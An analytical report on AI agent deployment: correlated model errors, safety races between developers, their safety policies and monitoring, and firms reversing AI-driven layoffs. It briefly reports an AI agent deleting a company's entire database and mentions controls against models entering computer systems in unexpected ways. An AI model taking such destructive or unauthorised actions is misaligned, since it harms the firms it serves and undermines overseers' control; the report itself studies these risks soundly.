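Each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both buy it, each is less likely to hire the candidate than if neither had. If the shared ranking puts her last, both firms miss her, whereas a second, independent ranking would give her another chance. As in the layoff trap, neither firm needs to know what the other is doing, so monoculture can cause harm without herding.

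Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the firms' own rankings will have this effect, however accurate those rankings are. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its next choice. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

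The result applies to firms that compete for the same thing, such as a job candidate, but not to two banks whose agents each serve only their own bank's customers. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

When agents serve separate customers, the main danger is that they fail at the same time. Suppose each of ten insurers has a 5 per cent chance of a serious agent failure in any month. If the failures are independent, all ten agents will practically never fail in the same month. If the failures all come from one shared model, all ten agents fail together in one month out of 20 on average. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second, customers can't turn to another insurer, and every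 firm needs its human staff back at once.

Buying different models gives less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Among 349 models tested on questions with more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

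*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If a firm uses a second model to check its agent, both may therefore miss the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from earlier research and a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. None of these studies measured agents taking actions, where different tools and permissions could make failures less alike.

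Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. This concentration may not result from herding. The engineers Pan and colleagues interviewed usually tested the strongest models they could get and chose the one that worked best. Firms that do this independently can easily choose the same model, so the concentration might persist even if firms stopped watching one another.

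### Learning from the first to fail

When a shared supplier fixes a problem after one customer's accident, the fix can also protect firms that use the supplier later. After the PocketOS accident, Railway restored the data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Amazon also made peer review mandatory after the Kiro accident.

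A large user base also finds faults sooner. If a model has a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks, a firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a week would take about two years, on average, to run into it. If 1,000 such firms use the model, about ten will run into the fault in the first week. If the vendor then fixes it promptly, nearly all the others will avoid it. On this argument, a firm that follows the crowd to a popular agent may end up with a safer system than one that chooses an obscure product.

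But followers benefit from a vendor's repair only if they deploy after it is made. When firms rush in together, as the 28 makers of honey drinks did in 1989, few of them can learn from the others' results. The vendor has to hear about the failure, and firms have little reason to publicise one. A vendor also cannot easily repair mistakes that customers make themselves, such as leaving a powerful access token where an agent can find it.

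### Insurance as a possible brake

Insurers could slow careless deployment by charging more for poorly supervised agents or refusing to cover them. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* compares simulated markets with and without insurance against losses from AI. The language model Qwen3-8B makes the decisions for all 300 firms. The losses are based on tests in which an autonomous agent did office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails. The researchers ran each version three times, over 300 simulated days.

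Insurance mainly led firms to adopt AI sooner. With insurance, 84 per cent of firms used AI by the end of the run, compared with 75 per cent without it. That 9-point gap was much smaller than the average over the whole run, which was 28.5 percentage points. With insurance, an average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt, compared with 4.33 without it.

Fewer firms went bankrupt with insurance, but AI seems to have caused more damage. Insurers paid $4.7 million in claims, and firms bore another $3.1 million in losses that could have been claimed. Without insurance, firms bore $4.6 million. If the insurers' and firms' losses in the insured market can simply be added, AI caused about two-thirds more damage there, presumably because more firms used it for longer. The firms' total capital still ended about 2 per cent higher with insurance.

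The simulation does not test the most plausible way for insurance to act as a brake. It holds moral hazard constant, so being insured makes firms neither more nor less careful. A real insurer might require human approval for deletions or payments before covering an agent, and a real firm might supervise its agent less once an insurer was paying for the mistakes. A language model playing a firm may also react to premiums and to its neighbours' choices quite differently from a human manager.

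## Whether competition reduces spending on safety

If ten insurers run their claims agents on one model, all ten depend on how carefully its developer tested it. Testing and monitoring cost money and delay releases, so a developer worried about falling behind its rivals has a reason to do less of both. Most of the evidence on how developers respond to this pressure concerns general-purpose models, not particular autonomous systems.

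### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each of n teams a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and deploys its AI.
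4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ shows how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 2, capability gives the strongest possible team a 2-point lead over the weakest, while skipping every precaution gains a team only 1 point.

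Suppose µ is 2, the enmity is 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 0.9. The danger depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(en) = 1. Both take full precautions and there is no disaster.
- If each knows only its own, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), which here is half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.7, so the risk of disaster is 30 per cent.
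- If each knows both, the stronger team chooses its lead divided by the enmity, which is 0.5. The risk is 50 per cent.

In the last case, the other team could overtake the leader if the leader were any safer. If the leader chose 0.8, its score would be 0.6, and the other team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.3. The other team would do so because it prefers an almost 30 per cent chance of success to none. The leader therefore cuts its precautions until the other team could catch up only by taking none.

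Knowing the rival's capability makes this race more dangerous because the teams are closely matched. If the weaker team's capability were 0.2, a leader that knew this could take full precautions, while one that knew only its own capability would still choose a precaution level of 0.7. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

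| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. The last row shows that knowing rivals' progress can also reduce the risk if enmity is low and capability matters little. A team that knows only its own modest capability cuts corners on safety in every race, but a team that can see it has a clear lead doesn't need to.

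Developers publish their systems' test results, so they probably know a good deal about one another's progress. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release new systems every few months and can recover from coming second. It also assumes that all precautions slow developers down, which is truer of a month of testing than of hiring more safety researchers.

### When safety pays

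A disaster in this model is equally bad for every team. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful teams also spend more and advance more slowly, but a careless team bears the risk of its own failure. Suppose two teams compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each expects 50. A careless team that is sure to finish first expects 90 if it has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but only 40 if it has a 60 per cent chance. Even a selfish team can therefore have reason to be careful if its own risk of failing is large enough.

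People may take such risks anyway. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a risk to the participant, capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers conclude that early unsafe choices, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and a taste for risk can lead to unsafe development. Developers may behave differently, however, because they have lawyers, safety staff and regulators to consider, and participants in a game do not.

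Safety can also help sales. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $50 million in delayed sales but wins it $80 million of business from banks that insist on seeing the results. The developer will run the tests even when competition is intense, and competition for those banks will encourage its rivals to run them too. This works only if the banks can tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

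Better safety tools can increase the risk of an accident. Suppose a cautious release has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident and a quick release has a 10 per cent chance. An accident would cost the developer $10 billion, and releasing quickly earns an extra $500 million. The additional risk costs $900 million on average, so the developer chooses the cautious release. A cheap monitoring tool then halves both risks. The additional risk now costs only $450 million, so the developer releases quickly, and the chance of an accident rises from 1 to 5 per cent.

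### Why developers might cooperate

Customers, courts and public opinion give developers reasons to be careful, but these reasons may be too weak. Customers can't easily see how well a developer tested a model, and they may not care about harm to other people. Courts usually act after the harm has happened, and they can't collect more than a company has. If the public blames the whole industry for an accident caused by one careless developer, the careful developers' reputations suffer too.

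Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the remaining problem as one of collective action. In this hypothetical example, a developer's payoff depends on its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer is careless** | 5 | 1 |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by being careless whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if both were careful than if both were careless. Askell and her co-authors identify five conditions that favour cooperation, four of which change a number in the table. "Shared upside" raises the 4, "shared downside" lowers the 1, "low exposure" raises the 0 and "low advantage" lowers the 5. The fifth, "high trust", makes each developer more confident that the other will be careful.

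Small changes in these payoffs can change whether a developer is careful. If customers punished a careless developer enough to reduce its payoff against a careful rival from 5 to 3, being careful would be the better response to a careful rival. The developer would then be careful if it thought its rival was more likely than not to be careful. If insurance or public support also raised the payoff for being careful against a careless rival from 0 to 0.5, the developer would be careful if it thought the chance of its rival being careful was above one in three.

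Askell and her co-authors also suggest correcting developers' mistaken beliefs, such as overestimates of how much their interests conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in a developer's own interest because it makes rivals more likely to race and increases various risks. A company that expects its rivals to race whatever it does will find this less persuasive.

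### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading developers take their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the reduction, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

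OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival's safeguards scored 40 out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 80, this condition alone would let OpenAI lower its score to 41, though the condition about overall risk might require a higher score.

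Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it does not invoke this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework requires OpenAI to announce when it lowers its requirements, but not when rivals' models influence one of these judgements.

Anthropic made a larger change when it dropped a conditional commitment to pause training from the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026. According to PC Gamer, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer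 paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

The current policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
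- If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a long lead can also take precautions without losing the race. The danger arises when the race is close. If some competitors in a close race are careless, Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay, though it does promise to "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

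Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change besides competition: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" to *Business Insider*. thezvi's critical blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments".

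### Testing time and a pause in training

Faster releases leave less time for tests. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests that "can keep up with this faster cadence". Experts still do slower, deeper examinations.

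A shorter review can be as good as a longer one, because software can run in a night the tests that once took people weeks. But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's policy involved a different trade-off, between frequent tests and thorough ones. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six, because the shorter schedule had favoured frequency.

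OpenAI later slowed down for safety. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

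The pause shows that a leading developer can accept a delay while its rivals continue, although it followed an accident. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its more capable models. This evidence bears directly on autonomous systems because models that use tools can act on other computers. OpenAI has not published anything that shows whether competition explains the earlier gap in monitoring.

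### Why spending is hard to judge

OpenAI also gave a rare figure for how much computing power a safeguard uses. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the model activity it monitors. The increase in the company's total computing depends on how much of its work is monitored. If the monitored work made up a quarter of the total, monitoring would add about 5 per cent.

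Developers seldom disclose what they spend on safety overall, and the total could mislead even if they did. Suppose a developer raises its safety budget from $100 million to $300 million while its total budget grows from $1 billion to $6 billion. Safety spending has tripled, but its share of the budget has halved, from 10 to 5 per cent. Total safety spending matters more for research that, once done, protects every model, while the share may matter more for monitoring, which has to grow with the number of agents at work. More money also can't always make up for less time, since a developer can buy more computing for its testers and still give them fewer days.

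Policy changes are even weaker evidence of a cut in safety spending. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and introduced regular risk reports in the same revision, so it could have spent more on safety afterwards. All the leading developers face strong competition, so researchers cannot compare them with a similar developer that has no rivals. Researchers could instead compare each developer's own releases, to see whether it spends fewer days on testing when a competitor has just launched a new model. Developers would have to publish the start and end dates of each round of tests to make this possible.

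### How safeguards spread

Firms can copy each other's precautions as well as their rush to deploy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It also believes the policy helped shape laws in California and New York. These are Anthropic's judgments of its own influence. Its competitors also faced the same public concern about AI, so some of the similarity may be spurious herding rather than imitation. Imitation can also spread looser terms, such as clauses that make a firm's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

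A joint commitment can reduce a company's fear of being the only one to take care. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the planned controls include checks that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is a risk of autonomous systems in particular.

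The accord is voluntary and states no penalty for ignoring it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can decide how far their own oversight extends. Londono (2026) is more favourable and sees the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

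Auditors could build trust between the companies, but revealing each company's progress could reduce safety. In the race model, learning that a rival is close behind can make a leader less careful. An audit that confirmed a company's safeguards without revealing its progress would avoid this problem.

State laws also impose some safety requirements. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York fine is small for the largest developers, which may worry more about bad publicity.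 A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

Laws about published frameworks may change the documents more than developers' conduct. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address the Californian and European rules, and the document describes how the company's practices fit them. OpenAI's older framework also covers practices that go beyond those rules. If a law holds developers to what they publish, they have a reason to promise less. Where outsiders can't check, developers can also announce a practice without carrying it out, which is known as decoupling.

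Some safeguards did change what developers do. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using these filters in May 2025. Anthropic could build them alone and at a reasonable cost, so the example doesn't show what a developer will do when safety threatens its competitive position. OpenAI has since called for California to require monitoring during training. OpenAI already bears much of the cost of such monitoring, so a legal requirement would stop its competitors from saving money by skipping it, as well as protecting the public.

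## When firms reverse course and rehire staff

A firm that has deployed an AI agent too early can still limit the damage by withdrawing it. When it does so, and whether other firms follow, may also help show why it deployed the agent.

### What each explanation predicts

In a reversal, a firm withdraws or scales back an automated system and often brings back human staff. Each explanation of why firms adopt these systems implies a different pattern of reversals.

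| Why firms adopted | What would make them retreat | How the retreat would look |
|---|---|---|
| They inferred the system's value from others' choices | A credible public failure | Sudden, with many firms leaving at once |
| They wanted approval | Respected firms leaving | Slow and unannounced |
| They followed a management fashion | Consultants and the press losing enthusiasm | Widespread, even at firms whose results had not changed |
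| They were racing rivals | Rivals leaving, or mounting losses | Late |
| They were learning from their own use | A poor result in a trial | Prompt and small, on different dates at different firms |

The retreat in the first row is sudden because cascades are fragile. Managers who want approval have a reason to be slow, because a manager who drops an agent while respected competitors keep theirs is alone in admitting a mistake. She can wait for others to drop theirs, or give the work back to people while her company still says it uses AI agents.

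Competition can lead a firm to keep an AI agent that is losing money. Suppose a retailer's agent costs it $2 million a year more than the staff it replaced, and there is a 30 per cent chance that next year's version will work well. If it does, and rivals have kept their agents, the retailer will earn $10 million more than if it had given up its own. Keeping the agent is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = $1 million, so the retailer keeps it. If rivals give up their agents and the gain falls to $5 million, keeping the agent is worth 0.3 × 5 − 2 = −$0.5 million, and the retailer gives it up too. But it would keep the agent if it expected to gain more than about $6.7 million from being the only one with a working agent. And if automating is profitable whatever rivals do, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*, the retailer will keep its agent even if they give up theirs.

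These patterns are hard to tell apart in practice. A bank that withdraws its voice bot a week after a competitor's bot fails may have been in a cascade, or it may have checked its own bot and found the same fault.

### Whether imitators quit sooner

Research on other decisions suggests that imitators do quit sooner. Rao, Greve and Davis (2001), in *Fool's Gold*, studied Wall Street analysts, who choose which companies to cover. Analysts were more likely to start covering a company if their peers had recently done so. Those who followed their peers tended to overestimate the company's future profits and were later more likely than other analysts to drop it. One would expect this of people who act on others' choices and then see the results for themselves. But an analyst can easily drop a company, while a bank that has dismissed its call-centre staff has to rebuild a team to reverse course.

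The decision to abandon a practice can also spread between firms. *Jumping Ship* (Greve, 1995) found that radio stations influenced one another to abandon the easy-listening format. As with adoption, some of this clustering can occur without imitation, since a fall in the audience for easy listening would give many stations the same reason to change.

*Learning to Let Go* (Gaba and Dokko, 2016) examined corporate venture capital units, which established companies use to invest in start-ups. A company's likelihood of closing its unit depended on how much it used the unit and on the career backgrounds of the managers it put in charge. These factors also affected how strongly the company responded when similar companies closed their units. By analogy, two banks that bought the same agent might react differently to a third bank's failure with it, depending on how much work the agent did and who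 ran it.

None of these studies concerns AI. Researchers could repeat the analyst test for AI agents by checking whether firms that deployed an agent soon after a rival were quicker to withdraw it than firms that deployed one independently.

### Klarna's partial retreat

Klarna was one of the first large companies to let an AI agent resolve customers' enquiries without a person.

- In October 2023 Klarna stopped recruiting and let its workforce shrink as people left.
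- In early 2024 it launched an AI assistant. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant was doing the work of about 700 full-time agents, according to CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*.
- By December 2024 Siemiatkowski had used an AI-generated version of himself to present the company's results. He said this was to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs, Fortune (2024) reported.
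- In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again, and Siemiatkowski said that customers should always be able to speak to a person. He acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on AI.
- In November 2025 he said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive.

The first sign of trouble is hard to date. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna's assistant could not handle complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction.

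It is also unclear whether Klarna dismissed anyone because of the assistant. Customer Experience Dive writes that the company laid off workers. But Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the agents worked for outside suppliers, that Klarna's need for them had fallen from 3,000 to a little over 2,000, and that no employees would lose their jobs in the short term. The suppliers may have dismissed people who never appeared in Klarna's staff numbers. Klarna laid off about 800 employees in 2022, before it had the assistant, and Siemiatkowski said none of them worked in customer service.

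Klarna gave up the idea that customers could do without people, but it kept its AI assistant, which did more work after the reversal than before it. Its spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, but its active users grew by 32 per cent, so the cost per user fell by about 10 per cent. *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later said Klarna was directly hiring only a "small number" of highly skilled people for its customer service. According to Computer Weekly, the company's total workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 to below 3,000.

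### Forty-five jobs at the Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts, which it reversed within weeks. When announcing the cuts, it said that its voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026), the bank was in fact offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. If so, the bank could have seen the first sign of trouble in its own rosters and doubted its plan without waiting for the bot to fail.

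The bank's claim would not have justified the cuts even if it had been right. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or the work of nine people on a 37.5-hour week. Each call would have to last about 50 minutes to keep 45 people busy. The bank may have expected calls to fall further, or the bot may have done other work, but those would have been reasons to wait for results before cutting jobs.

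The bank may well have kept using the bot. Reversing the job cuts was easy because the bank acted so soon. Most of the experienced staff were presumably still available, and the bank had not yet reorganised its call centre to work without them.

### What Ford did

Ford's case is less clear than most headlines suggest. Fuller accounts support a slower and messier story than *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026), which describes the carmaker as hiring engineers after laying them off for AI.

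- In 2019 Ford announced a restructuring that cut about 7,000 white-collar jobs, to make the company less bureaucratic. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It’s Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces Ford's recent shortage of expertise to this decision.
- In 2023 Ford ranked 23rd in J.D. Power's Initial Quality Study, which counts the problems that owners report in a car's first 90 days. Defects in its redesigned Super Duty truck slowed production.
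- Between 2023 and 2026 it built up a group of about 350 experienced technical specialists.
- In June 2026 Ford came top among mass-market brands in the same study, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles, according to J.D. Power. That week its executives told reporters about the specialists.

Despite its title, The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes the 350 as "rehired, newly hired, or promoted". Some came from suppliers and other carmakers. Even if all of them had lost their jobs in Ford's 2019 restructuring, they would make up only 5 per cent of those cuts.

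Ford's executives admitted relying too much on AI. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that feeding its design requirements into AI would produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. But Poon was vague about why the experienced engineers had left, and nothing he said shows that Ford dismissed them to replace them with AI.

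Ford has also kept its AI tools and added to them. One system uses smartphones to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line, and alerts a worker when it finds a fault. Ford runs it in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). A tool that alerts a worker is not an autonomous system, so the case offers little evidence of how firms withdraw autonomy. Ford also added more than 100,000 automated AI tests of its software, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the engineers. Ford still leads American carmakers in recalls, although these partly reflect faults in older designs.

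### Replacement that has lasted

Automation has worked better at IBM. Illingworth, citing IBM's own case study, reports that the company's internal agent for personnel matters, AskHR, answers 94 per cent of employees' questions without passing them to a person. IBM sells AI systems to other companies, so it has a reason to publicise this figure.

An AI agent that answers 94 per cent of questions may save much less than 94 per cent of staff time, because the questions left for staff may take longer. Suppose that out of every 100 questions, the agent answers 94 simple ones that would take a person two minutes each, and leaves six difficult ones that take 30 minutes each. The agent would save staff 188 minutes but leave them 180 minutes of work, so it would save only about half of their time. A firm that cut 94 per cent of the team would soon have to hire people back.

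IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. Its head of human resources said this included jobs "that we're being told AI can do". IBM still uses AskHR to answer HR questions. The IBM and Klarna cases suggest that replacement lasts more often for particular tasks than for whole jobs.

### How common reversals are

Estimates of how often firms reverse AI-related cuts range from about 5 per cent to more than two-thirds, mainly because they are percentages of different groups. All of the estimates come from organisations that sell to employers. SHL sells staff assessments, Robert Half sells recruitment services, and Careerminds, Orgvue and Visier sell tools for workforce planning or analysis.

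SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) details SHL's survey, and Hong details Robert Half's. Tilo's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* (2026) covers the Careerminds survey, and Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* covers Orgvue's. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* uses companies' personnel records instead of a survey.

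| Sponsor and sample | Result | Percentage of whom |
|---|---|---|
| SHL: 2,036 employed adults, June and July 2026 | 19% in the US and 13% in the UK said an employer had replaced them with AI and asked them back | All employed respondents |
| Robert Half: US hiring managers, July 2026 | 32% had reinstated the same or similar roles | Managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI |
| Careerminds: 600 HR professionals, February 2026 | 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Organisations that had made AI-led layoffs |
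| Orgvue: over 1,000 business leaders, 2025 | 55% said they had made the wrong decision | The 39% who had made redundancies because of AI |
| Visier: 2.4 million employees at 142 companies | 5.3% returned to the same company | Everyone laid off, for any reason |

SHL's figure is the hardest to believe. Hong's headline refers to "nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI", but the figure is a percentage of all employed respondents, which is a far larger claim. The United States has about 160 million employed people, so 19 per cent would be around 30 million. Hong also quotes figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which show that employers cited AI in about 176,000 announced job cuts in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Announcements miss many job losses, but even 100 times that number would be well below 30 million. Some respondents may have counted a lost task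 or shift as being replaced, or blamed AI for a layoff that had another cause. The survey also counts invitations to return, not completed rehires.

Robert Half's result is more plausible but easy to misread. Its article *The AI hiring paradox* words a similar finding as "3 in 10 employers", which sounds like a percentage of all employers. But in McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14 per cent of respondents reported AI-related staff reductions. If 32 per cent of organisations with such reductions had reinstated roles, that would be about 4.5 per cent of all organisations. A manager who cut 50 positions and reinstated one would count in that figure, and the person hired for the reinstated position might be someone new.

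Careerminds asked how many roles had been refilled, which is more informative, but it surveyed only people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Its sample therefore favours quick reversals and could not include one that took three years. CareerMetrics' *AI Layoffs Are Backfiring* reports that about half of the rehiring took place within six months, which is unsurprising given this sample.

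Visier's records don't rely on memory or self-reporting, but they cover layoffs of every kind. They run from 2018 to 2024 and count people who returned within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, so they end before most firms had AI agents. They show that some rehiring is normal. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen, and Visier's Andrea Derler said in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) that it was hard to tell why. The records also omit cases where a firm hires someone new to do the old job, which Robert Half's survey counts.

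The label "AI layoff" is unreliable. NJBIA reports that in a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59 per cent admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial problems. A company that blames AI for cuts it made to save money, then rehires when its finances improve, has not reversed a decision about AI.

Gartner predicts that 30 per cent of employees laid off because of AI will need to be rehired by 2029. It also expects half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI to refill the positions by 2027, under new job titles. But only 20 per cent of the 321 customer service leaders it surveyed in October 2025 had reduced their staff, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). Gartner's forecasts do not show how many firms have reversed course so far.

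### Why firms delay

Money already spent on an agent should not affect whether a firm keeps it, but a manager who approved the spending may want more time to prove herself right. Public promises also make it harder to reverse course. Siemiatkowski had told journalists and investors for more than a year how much work Klarna's AI was doing, which made any retreat more embarrassing. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, so companies prefer to undo them quietly.

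Delay can also be rational once the staff have gone. Suppose an agent loses a firm $1 million a year compared with the team it replaced, and rebuilding the team would cost $3 million. If the firm expects a working version within two years, it waits, because waiting would cost at most $2 million. If it had kept the team during the trial, it could have switched back at once for almost nothing, so the dismissals cause some of the delay.

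Rebuilding is expensive partly because knowledge leaves with the staff. At Ford, according to The Next Web, experienced engineers left before they could pass on what they knew to the systems meant to do their work. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* reports that 33 per cent of HR professionals in the Careerminds survey said their organisation had lost critical skills after AI-led layoffs. Firms may not notice the loss straight away, because they seldom document all the work their employees do. Betsy Summers of Forrester gives the examples of sensing people's moods and holding impromptu meetings, which would not appear in a list of tasks for an agent.

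Former employees may also ask for better terms. In SHL's survey, 51 per cent of workers who had been asked back wanted a substantial pay rise, 42 per cent wanted written guarantees of job security and 40 per cent wanted to know how AI would affect their role. Beaumont says many people do not want to return to a company that laid them off, but in her own company's survey only 8 per cent of workers replaced by AI said they would not return under any circumstances.

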